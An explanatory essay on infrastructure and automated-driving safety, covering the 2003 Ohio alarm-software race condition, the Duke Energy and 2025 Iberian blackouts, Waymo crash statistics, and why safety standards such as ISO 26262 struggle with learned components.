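Control room staff can't watch every reading from a grid, so software checks the readings against set limits and raises an alarm when conditions worsen. At FirstEnergy, the utility where the blackout began, this alarm software stopped working just after 14:14. It stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up until they overflowed their allotted memory. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate data, but the operators got no warning that the alarms had failed, so they took the lack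 of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

| Time | FirstEnergy's computers and staff | The grid |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm | Voltages already falling |
| 14:27 | No alarm | Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects |
| 14:41 | Main alarm server fails, backup takes over | – |
| 14:54 | Backup fails | – |
| 15:05 | No alarm | Harding–Chamberlin line fails |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | – |
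| 15:32 | No alarm | Hanna–Juniper line fails |
| 15:41 | No alarm | Star–South Canton line fails for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the technicians about the alarms | – |
| 16:05 | – | Sammis–Star line fails |
| 16:10 to 16:12 | – | The failure spreads and the grid breaks into islands |

The backup server failed because it took over the alarm program in its stalled state. This was a common-cause failure, since the same fault disabled both servers. After the restart at 15:08, diagnostics showed every program running, and the technicians did not ask the control room whether the alarms had returned.

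Several phone calls could have alerted the operators. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP called about the brief trip of the Star–South Canton line, but FirstEnergy's operator saw no sign of it on his own system and dismissed the report.

The task force found that trees caused all three line failures between 15:05 and 15:41, mainly because FirstEnergy had let them grow too tall rather than because overloaded lines had sagged. The first line was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it failed. Each failure then pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

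The regional grid operator, MISO, should have provided a second check. Its state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the whole grid from scattered measurements, gave a faulty result around midday because its records showed a disconnected line as in service. An engineer switched off the program's automatic runs to correct this, then went to lunch without switching them back on. The estimator was still not producing usable results when the first FirstEnergy line failed, and MISO got no valid analysis until 15:41. A similar record error would also make the power flow checks that researchers use to catch errors by learned dispatch models unreliable.

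The operators had an hour to act between the first line failure and the loss of the Sammis–Star line, after which the blackout spread too fast to stop. According to the investigators' modelling, cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept that line in service.

### Finding a fault that lasted milliseconds

General Electric (GE), which supplied the alarm software, traced the stall to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes run with a particular timing. For example, if two processes share a counter that stands at 7, each may read 7, add 1 and write back 8, leaving the counter at 8 instead of 9. Programmers normally prevent this with a lock that makes one process wait for the other. In GE's software, a coding error let two processes write to the same data at once, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless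 loop.

The fault occurred only if the two processes collided within a window of a few milliseconds, so ordinary testing was very unlikely to trigger it. GE's engineers went through the code and the records of that afternoon, then inserted delays into the program while feeding it alarms. The delays widened the window, and the engineers reproduced the fault about eight weeks after the blackout.

GE said its customers had run the software for more than three million hours without encountering the fault. By the 3/*n* rule, that record was consistent with a rate of one failure per million hours. At that rate, failures would occur on average once every 114 years in a single control room and about once a year across a hundred control rooms.

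Once the engineers knew the cause, GE told other users of the software how to deal with the fault. A survey of Canadian utilities found none that used it.

Fixing the fault in FirstEnergy's alarm software did not remove every cause of the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions of the people and organisations involved rather than to the alarm processor's failure. That seems right, because the software had failed before, in other ways, and the company had no independent check on it. A small separate program could have sent a test alarm every minute and sounded a buzzer if the alarm did not appear. Operators who knew that the alarms had failed could have checked the readings by hand.

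### Duke Energy's rotating outages

Duke Energy and other operators underestimated demand during Winter Storm Elliott, and on 24 December 2022 Duke cut power to about 500,000 customers in the Carolinas. It meant to rotate the outages so that no group of customers would be without heating for long.

Rotating an outage among customers is harder than just switching them off. A utility that is 1,000 MW short first disconnects a group of customers who use that much. Later it disconnects a second group and reconnects the first. But after an outage in freezing weather, every heater in the first group starts at once, so that group may briefly need, say, 1,500 MW. The utility then has to find another 500 MW or reconnect the group in stages.

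Duke's software for managing this switching malfunctioned, so staff had to restore many customers by hand, and some outages lasted far longer than planned. South Carolina's Office of Regulatory Staff reviewed the event and listed software failures alongside power plant failures, poor demand forecasts and poor communication with customers, according to Maryland Matters' *A year after devastating winter storm, power plant problems ‘still likely’*. Duke agreed to 101 corrective actions and said within a year that it had completed most of them. The article does not explain what went wrong in the code.

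The software made the rolling blackouts, a last resort, work badly, though it did not cause the power shortage. Utilities rarely use such emergency tools under real conditions. The neighbouring Tennessee Valley Authority, founded in 1933, had never imposed rolling blackouts before that storm.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years, and the first there in which excessive voltage drove the collapse. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) summarises the findings of the panel's final report, published in March 2026.

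Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while long, lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage.

That morning, power flows and voltages had begun to swing. French and Spanish operators calmed the swings with agreed measures, but these also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Spain's main tools for lowering it were shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Staff had disconnected some reactors while the voltage was low during the swings and had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

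Power plants absorbed too little reactive power. Many wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less whenever they generated less. Some conventional plants absorbed less than Spain's rules required. pv magazine reported that operators also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

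At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, removing 355 MW of generation. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the transformer's overvoltage protection had switched it off. The plants connected through it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco, 24 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected. Digital Substation puts the total loss at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

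Each disconnection protected one plant's equipment but raised the voltage for the others. In Virginia, many data centres similarly activated their protection at once in July 2024 and again in July 2026, disturbing the grid they shared. In Spain, many of the protection settings did not match the rules or what the grid required. Spain also allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little margin between the permitted voltage and the level at which plants began to disconnect.

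The automatic emergency scheme could not stop the collapse. It disconnected customers, which is the right response to a shortage of generation but also unloads the lines and tends to raise the voltage. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said that the accumulated events went far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. That is true of the final cascade, but the company has an interest in saying so, and the slow manual switching was the company's own practice.

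### Did AI play a part in the Iberian blackout?

In *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the Iberian blackout as an example of AI failure. They call it particularly instructive because the grid had "extensive AI integration", and write that AI systems for forecasting and stability support gave no early warning and became "effectively unresponsive".

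The official findings do not support this. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse to oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differing voltage practices, rapid cuts in output and generator disconnections. Neither this list nor the panel's summary of root causes includes AI. Xiao and colleagues do not name the AI systems they mean or say who ran them. Their sources on the blackout are a paper about Portugal's health service, a general article on blackouts and a market analyst's note from the week after. For the claim that the grid's data missed fast local faults, they cite a paper from 2022, three years before the blackout.

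The Iberian blackout should therefore not count as an AI failure. It also doesn't show that AI is safe in a grid, because the absence of AI from the list of causes doesn't show how well any forecasting model performed that day. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not explain some of the early generator disconnections because the plants' owners had no fault recordings. But the missing recordings are not evidence that a learned model was involved, and fixed protection settings are a far more likely explanation.

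*Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, from heise online, lists a lack of automation among the factors behind the blackout in Spain. Reactors that switched on automatically as the voltage rose would probably have helped, and they would need only a voltage measurement and a threshold, not machine learning.

### Locating, reproducing and removing a fault

GE's engineers could find the Ohio fault in the code, reproduce it on demand, remove it, and then rerun the test that had exposed it. Engineers can do only some of this with learned components.

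A learned model's mistake can be easier to reproduce than a race condition, which depends on timing that nobody records. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can replay a crash repeatedly if the car logged its sensor data. They could do the same with a load forecast if the operator had kept the inputs and the version of the model.

Faults are harder to locate in a neural network than in ordinary software, because the network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers set during training, and usually no single one is wrong. Engineers can often explain the error in broader terms, as PJM did when it found that its training data contained nothing like the cold of December 2022. They then know what data to add, but they don't have a specific line of code to correct.

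Removing the fault is even harder, because an update can change the software's behaviour in unrelated situations, as Waymo's did around school buses, and tests may not reveal the change. Xiao and colleagues have better support here when they argue, drawing on earlier research, that models with equal test results can behave very differently in use.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that on every day in an operator's records the wind was light, so the temperature people felt, *F*, equalled the measured temperature, *T*. Two models fit those records perfectly:

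Model A: demand = 100 − *T*

Model B: demand = 100 − *F*

Demand is in thousands of megawatts and temperature in degrees Celsius. Testing on the old records cannot distinguish the models. Then, in a windy storm, the measured temperature is −5 and the felt temperature is −20. Model A predicts 105,000 MW and model B predicts 120,000 MW. An engineer could notice the difference by reading formulas this short, but nobody can read a large network that way.

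Conventional systems have this advantage only when the trouble is a fault in the code. The Iberian collapse arose from the combined behaviour of many plants, settings and operating rules, so there was no faulty line of code to correct, and the remedies involve changing requirements across the whole grid. Some failures of AI products, however, were ordinary programming or design errors, such as Uber's rule for discarding a pedestrian's past positions and ERCOT's double-counting of holidays, and programmers could find and correct both.

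A stalled program is easier to notice than a wrong prediction. FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped producing anything, so a test alarm, which the company lacked, would have exposed the fault within a minute. PJM's forecast for 23 December 2022 was 9,000 MW too low, but it arrived on time and in the usual format.

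## What crash statistics show about automated driving

Individual failures show what an automated car can do wrong, but not how often it happens or whether human drivers would have crashed more over the same miles. Answering those questions requires the number of crashes, the miles driven and a crash rate for human drivers in comparable conditions. Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage. Its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets, but it is not yet clear whether they also have fewer deaths per mile.

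### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safer

Deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet can drive a long way without one and prove very little. The 3/*n* rule, which limits what a clean record around school buses can show, applies to miles too. A fleet needs

*n* ≈ 3/*r*

miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its true rate is below *r* deaths per mile. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to autonomous cars for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they arrived at 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

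The required mileage has changed little since. NHTSA estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which requires 272 million miles. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles because a lower human fatality rate takes more miles to test against.

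A fleet that has had a death must drive more miles to support the same claim. At the latest rate, the requirement rises from 294 million miles to about 465 million with one death and about 617 million with two.

Small improvements take far longer to detect. For a fleet whose death rate is lower than that of human drivers by a fraction *A*, Kalra and Paddock's formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference works out at

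*n* ≈ 6.2 × (1 − *A*) / (*A*² × *r*)

If automated vehicles had a death rate similar to that of human drivers in 2013, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, because about 96 people would have to die first. Detecting a 20% improvement on the human rate would take more than 11 billion miles, and detecting a 5% improvement would take about 215 billion.

Showing a large improvement takes much less driving. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would average about 1.3 deaths in 617 million miles. It would have an 87% chance of having two or fewer, which would be enough to show that it was safer. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, more than 90 million of them since the start of the year. At that pace, it would reach 617 million during 2028.

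All these figures assume that the fleet stays the same throughout, but Waymo's software changes every few weeks or months. They also leave out everything about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much a record of safe driving adds to engineers' existing confidence, since nobody would develop a car without many other precautions. It finds that strong claims are still hard to prove with this approach.

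### Waymo's own results

Injuries are now common enough to measure. In 2025 the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

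Waymo has since extended the same methods to 271.3 million miles. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences it published. The intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events and treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
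| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts include crashes that other people caused. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72, and seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

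The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary a good deal within a city. It also raises the injury benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

### An independent count and the insurance claims

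The best check on these results comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. After they removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes of an automated car on a public road, 736 remained. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

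Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06.

| Crash type | Waymo's crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60–75% lower |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68–89% lower |
| Waymo hit a car from behind | 2 | 91% lower | 63–98% lower |
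| Another car hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Side-on or angled | 23 | 61% lower | 41–74% lower |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 85% lower | 60–94% lower |
| Cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The cyclist figure looks bad for Waymo but is based on three crashes. Waymo's later count of nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65, is better evidence. The rate at which robotaxis are hit from behind appears to be lower than for human drivers, which is evidence against critics who sometimes suspect that robotaxis brake so abruptly that other drivers run into them.

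Insurance claims include many crashes that nobody reports to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment.

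*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently. The request is reasonable because a bump that is cheap to repair on an ordinary car can be expensive to repair on one covered in sensors, though the request concerns prices more than injuries.

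### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo's advantage varies greatly with the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS uses 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported injuries explains only part of this gap. Much of the rest is probably because IIHS used the wider urban area, while Waymo concentrated on the busy districts its cars serve. This may also be why IIHS found only a 35% reduction in all crashes in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests instead that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report.

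One comparison deliberately favors human drivers by setting all 183 of Waymo's injury crashes, including the minor ones, against the IIHS rate for only those injuries that people reported to the police. Waymo's rate is still about 55% lower, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers across the four cities. Waymo's injury rate therefore seems to be lower than the human rate, but the 82% figure is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

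Streetsblog USA argues that the average human driver is far too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that comparing robotaxis with the average shows how they change the risk on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles alert, sober people drive. According to figures cited by Kalra and Paddock, alcohol played a role in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Even if careful drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, they would have had about 29 over Waymo's mileage, compared with Waymo's three.

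Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared reportable crashes of driverless cars with those of human drivers. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless share rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between the human and driverless injury rates. They can't account for most of Waymo's overall advantage, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

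### Who produced the figures, and for which cars

Waymo's employees wrote many of these studies, and Waymo took part in the Swiss Re research. The company responds that federal rules require it to report the crashes and that anyone can download its data and repeat the analysis. The similar result IIHS reached by a different method is stronger evidence, but IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage, so an error there would affect both. The serious injury count is also uncertain, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the severity as unknown when it can't get one. Three more serious crashes would reduce the 95% figure to 90%.

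The results cover slow driving in good weather. They exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little and stopped driving in November 2026. None of its cities in the study gets much snow. Of the Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 48% happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, which may make its cars look worse, since a larger share of their crashes happened in the dark.

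Too few deaths have occurred to support many conclusions about the risk of fatal crashes. The national death rate is a poor benchmark for Waymo's cities, where human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, according to IIHS data. This rate is higher than the national one partly because it counts a fatal crash between two cars twice. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one involvement over the 50 million miles IIHS studied, so Waymo's record of none was little evidence of a lower rate. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six, and Waymo could demonstrate a lower rate only if it had been in at most one fatal crash.

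Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and a person died. Waymo also points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for crashes caused by human mistakes, but simulating those crashes can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

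Waymo's crash record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says those companies' crash rates can't be known without mileage data. An earlier comparison in San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's, so one company's rate can't be used to estimate the other's. Tesla publishes crash rates for its driver assistance, but those measure the software and a human supervisor together.

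Even industry-wide crash data come mostly from Waymo. Jang compared the mix of crash types rather than their frequency, so the study didn't need mileage data. But Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes under one definition of "driverless" and 99.8% under another. The share depends on the definition because companies fill in the federal form differently.

### Fewer crashes, but stranger ones

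Jang's comparison shows that driverless cars crash in different ways from human drivers. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, driverless cars hit another car from behind only 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while human drivers did both equally often. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes were also much rarer. In sideswipes between cars going the same way, the driverless car was standing still 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human drivers. Jang classified the crashes with a language model that identified the type correctly only 74% of the time, but its errors with single-vehicle crashes tended to understate the difference.

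Most crashes by human drivers result from lapses. For example, a driver who looks at a phone for four seconds may hit the car ahead despite knowing how to avoid it. Software does not get drunk or bored, so it prevents most of these crashes. Its errors occur in situations that it misinterprets despite constant monitoring, such as when a person is under the car or an officer has stepped out of view.

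An automated fleet can crash much less often than human drivers and still have some crashes that almost no person would cause. Suppose human drivers cause 100 crashes over some distance, 90 through lapses and 10 for other reasons. Software that prevents 80 of the lapse-related crashes but adds five bizarre ones would have 25 crashes, or 75% fewer. News coverage will concentrate on the five bizarre crashes, because a prevented crash leaves no event to report.

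The average also doesn't reflect the risk of common-cause failures. The intervals in Waymo's results assume that crashes are independent, so they don't account for a fleet-wide fault that has not happened yet. Waymo's cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected. To outweigh that reduction, one bad update would have to cause more than 841 injury crashes before anyone stopped the fleet.

### Does a lower total justify new kinds of harm?

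Many road safety officials think automated cars should be judged largely by their crash statistics. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. More than 36,000 people died on American roads in 2025. Adkins also told Smart Cities Dive that consistent data over millions of miles should count for more than a single viral video. Delaying a safer car until it is perfect leaves people at risk of crashes it would have prevented, including those caused by drunk drivers.

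Total injuries can fall while injuries to one group rise. Suppose human drivers injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians in a city each year, and robotaxis would change this to 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Injuries would fall by half, but pedestrians would be worse off for the benefit of people in cars, without having agreed to it. A sensible requirement is that the injury rate should not rise for any group of road users. Waymo appears to meet it for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom its cars injure much less often than human drivers do, though its figures don't separate out children or people with disabilities.

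Crash statistics leave out some harm, such as when a robotaxi holds up an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child. Teoh and colleagues also point out that more traffic could offset part of the safety benefit. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries rose. Robotaxi trips that replace car trips are well within that margin, but those that replace train trips are not, because they take no human-driven cars off the road.

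Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers helps determine whether the cars should be on the road. Once they are, the relevant comparison for a flaw such as the one around school buses is between the current fleet and the same fleet after a fix or a temporary restriction. If either would prevent the harm at modest cost, the injuries avoided elsewhere don't justify leaving the flaw in place. The case for tolerating new kinds of harm is strongest when the company doesn't yet know how to prevent them and removing the cars would lead to more injuries.

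### Why power grids have no comparable figure

A similar statistic for grids would need a count of failures involving AI, a measure of how much operators used it, and a record of the same work done without it, all of which are missing. Grid incident reports seldom identify the type of software involved, and no regulator collects an equivalent of mileage, such as the hours in which a machine-learning forecast influenced which plants ran.

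*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided reported incidents involving automated cars by miles driven in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. This rate can't be compared with one for human drivers because the incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses, while the miles came from California alone. Researchers could not calculate even a flawed rate like this for power grids.

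Even with better reporting, serious power shortages would be too rare to show quickly whether AI makes them more frequent. If a region normally has one every ten years, then by the 3/*n* rule it would have to operate for 30 years without one to show that AI had not increased their frequency. North America's nine grid operators together would need more than three years without one. Those operators share weather and forecasting software, so their records are not independent. They also make other changes at the same time, such as to how well gas plants withstand the cold, which makes the effect of AI hard to isolate.

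Forecast errors would be easier to study because they occur every day. An operator could run a simple conventional forecast alongside its learned model and publish how often each one's error exceeded the available reserves. A few years of these records would show whether the learned model did better on dangerous days as well as on average, though they would not measure the risk of a blackout.

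## How safety engineering for learned systems differs from conventional practice

Crash statistics accumulate only once a system is in use, so safety engineers try to show beforehand that it will be acceptably safe. Their method works fairly well for power steering, boilers and protective relays. It starts from a precise statement of what each part must do, but nobody can write that statement in full for a network that recognises pedestrians.

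### From a hazard to a test

IEC 61508, an international standard completed in 2000, describes the general method for electronic safety equipment. Engineers list the hazards, decide how often each one is tolerable, and work out how reliable the protection must be. Without protection, the pressure in a hypothetical boiler would exceed the safe limit once every ten years. If the owner can tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years, the automatic shutdown may fail in at most one of every 500 emergencies, which corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 2 in the standard.

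| Level | Chance of failure when needed, for equipment that rarely acts | Dangerous failures per hour, for equipment in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, adapts the method to road vehicles. Engineers grade each hazard from A to D by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control. A power steering motor that turned the wheels by itself at speed would get the worst rating on all three, which makes it grade D.

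The engineers then write requirements that would prevent the hazard. One might be that the computer must cut power to the motor if the two sensors measuring the driver's effort disagree by more than 10% for 20 milliseconds. They trace this requirement to particular lines of code and tests, such as feeding in a disagreement of 11% and timing the response. A separate chip that can also cut the power protects against a fault in the main computer. The driver can still steer with the motor off, though it takes more effort.

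For a grade D hazard, the hardware should fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers calculate a steering computer's rate from the known failure rates of its parts, because no company tests one for that long. If the parts together fail once in a million hours, and automatic checks catch 99.5% of those failures in time to shut the motor off, the dangerous remainder is 0.5% of 10⁻⁶, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is half the limit.

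This calculation works for random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint. Software doesn't wear out, and programming errors are present from the start, so both standards rely mainly on careful development methods, such as reviews, coding rules and tests that run every branch of the program. Those methods miss some faults. The alarm software in Ohio ran for more than three million hours before its timing error caused a failure.

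### Human drivers and the hardware target

American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. (The death rate is slightly higher, because some crashes kill more than one person.) At an average speed of 30 mph, that is

30 ÷ 100,000,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour

or one every 3.3 million hours. The strictest hardware target in ISO 26262 is 30 times lower.

The grade D hardware target applies to one hazard at a time, and a car has many, so meeting it does not mean that a car is 30 times safer than a human driver. Thirty hazards, each at the limit, would together equal the human rate if every failure killed someone, though most would not. The human rate also includes every cause of a fatal crash, from drink to black ice, while the hardware target covers only broken parts and not errors that a robotaxi can make with flawless hardware, such as misjudging a towed pickup.

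Engineers can estimate a car's hardware failure rate from data on its parts before anyone builds the car. Driving decisions can't be broken down into parts with known failure rates, so engineers have to count crashes over a very large number of miles.

### How grids cope with broken parts

Grid engineers assume that any component can fail and plan for the grid to keep working without it. Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 400 MW. Under the N-1 rule, the operator limits the total to 800 MW, so that if one line fails, the other two can carry 400 MW each. Another failure would then overload the last line, so staff have to prepare the grid for it, typically within about half an hour. In this case, they would start power plants inside the city until the two lines carry only 400 MW between them.

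The same reasoning sets the minimum reserve, which has to replace the largest single source the operator could lose, often a nuclear reactor or an imported supply.

Protective relays work without the control room. A common type divides the voltage on a line by the current, and a short circuit makes that ratio drop sharply. The closer the short circuit is to the relay, the lower the ratio. On a line with a total impedance of 10 ohms, engineers might set the relay to open the breaker without delay when the ratio falls below 8 ohms, which corresponds to the nearest 80% of the line. Between 8 and 12 ohms, the relay would wait about a third of a second so that equipment closer to the short circuit can act first. If a breaker fails to open, backup relays open the ones around it.

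A distance relay disconnects a power line when the ratio of voltage to current falls below a set value. An engineer can write its whole specification on a page, and technicians can check it by injecting test currents. Such relays can still disconnect a line when they shouldn't. In the 2003 blackout, a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, which had no short circuit, because heavy current and low voltage had pushed the ratio below the relay's setting. This was a functional insufficiency in a device with no learned component, since the relay operated exactly as set. NERC later wrote a standard on how much load relays must tolerate.

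Planners usually aim for generation shortages to cause load shedding on no more than one day in ten years. They simulate thousands of possible years with different weather and random plant breakdowns, then add capacity until the simulated shortages are rare enough. This method is weakest in its assumption about how breakdowns are related. If 100 equal plants each break down 5% of the time, independently, the chance that 24 or more are out of service at the same time is about one in nine billion. But PJM lost nearly a quarter of its fleet during Winter Storm Elliott, because one cold front froze many plants at once.

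Conventional safety engineering therefore also has trouble with common causes and unforeseen situations. Learned components make both problems harder to find and to limit.

### Where learned components break the method

A requirement such as "detect every pedestrian" is incomplete without a definition of a pedestrian, which should cover a person in a wheelchair, a child behind a parked car, somebody carrying a mattress and a woman lying under the front bumper. Engineers use a learned model because they can't list all the cases. The training examples serve as the specification, so anything missing from them is also missing from the specification. By contrast, the requirement for a load forecast is easy to state (match tomorrow's demand) but impossible to meet exactly, so engineers can only decide how large an error is tolerable, and on which days.

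Learned systems are harder to test than ordinary software. Neither can be tested on every input, but programmers can read ordinary code to find where its behaviour changes. If the code cuts the motor at a 10% disagreement, tests at 9.9% and 10.1% cover a great deal. A neural network has no such visible boundaries. The number of possible one-megapixel colour images has more than seven million digits, and two images that look identical to a person may fall on different sides of a boundary. Code coverage, the usual measure of test quality, also loses its meaning, because a network performs mostly the same multiplications and additions for every input and a single test image can exercise almost all of its code.

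Learned systems are harder to retest after an update than conventional software. When programmers change one module of a conventional program, they can work out which other modules use it and retest those. But retraining can alter every parameter in a neural network, so engineers have no equally reliable way to limit what they must retest.

Errors also cluster. Suppose a network fails to detect a pedestrian in 1% of camera frames, and the car needs only one detection in ten frames to brake in time. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But the misses might all come from one pedestrian in a hundred, whose clothing the network never recognises. The error rate per frame would still be 1%, but the car would fail to brake in time for one pedestrian in a hundred. A second network trained on the same images may help very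 little, because it may miss the same pedestrians.

Dai and colleagues distinguish limits on the content or style of a language model's output, such as its topic or tone, from physical limits that an action must satisfy at every moment, such as the capacity of a power line. A developer can instruct a model never to overload a line, but Dai and colleagues point out that "prompts are not enforceable constraints". They argue that such a model can only propose actions, and that something outside it must decide which ones to carry out.

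The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. That advice keeps learned components out of boiler shutdown systems, but it doesn't help a company whose product can't work without them.

### Standards for systems that work as designed

ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, deals with harm from functional insufficiencies. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are dangerous for the system and whether anyone knows about them. They then try to fix or avoid the known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones through simulation, road testing and analysis of what could confuse each sensor. The towed pickup in Phoenix was an unknown dangerous situation until December 2023, and after the recall there was a test for it.

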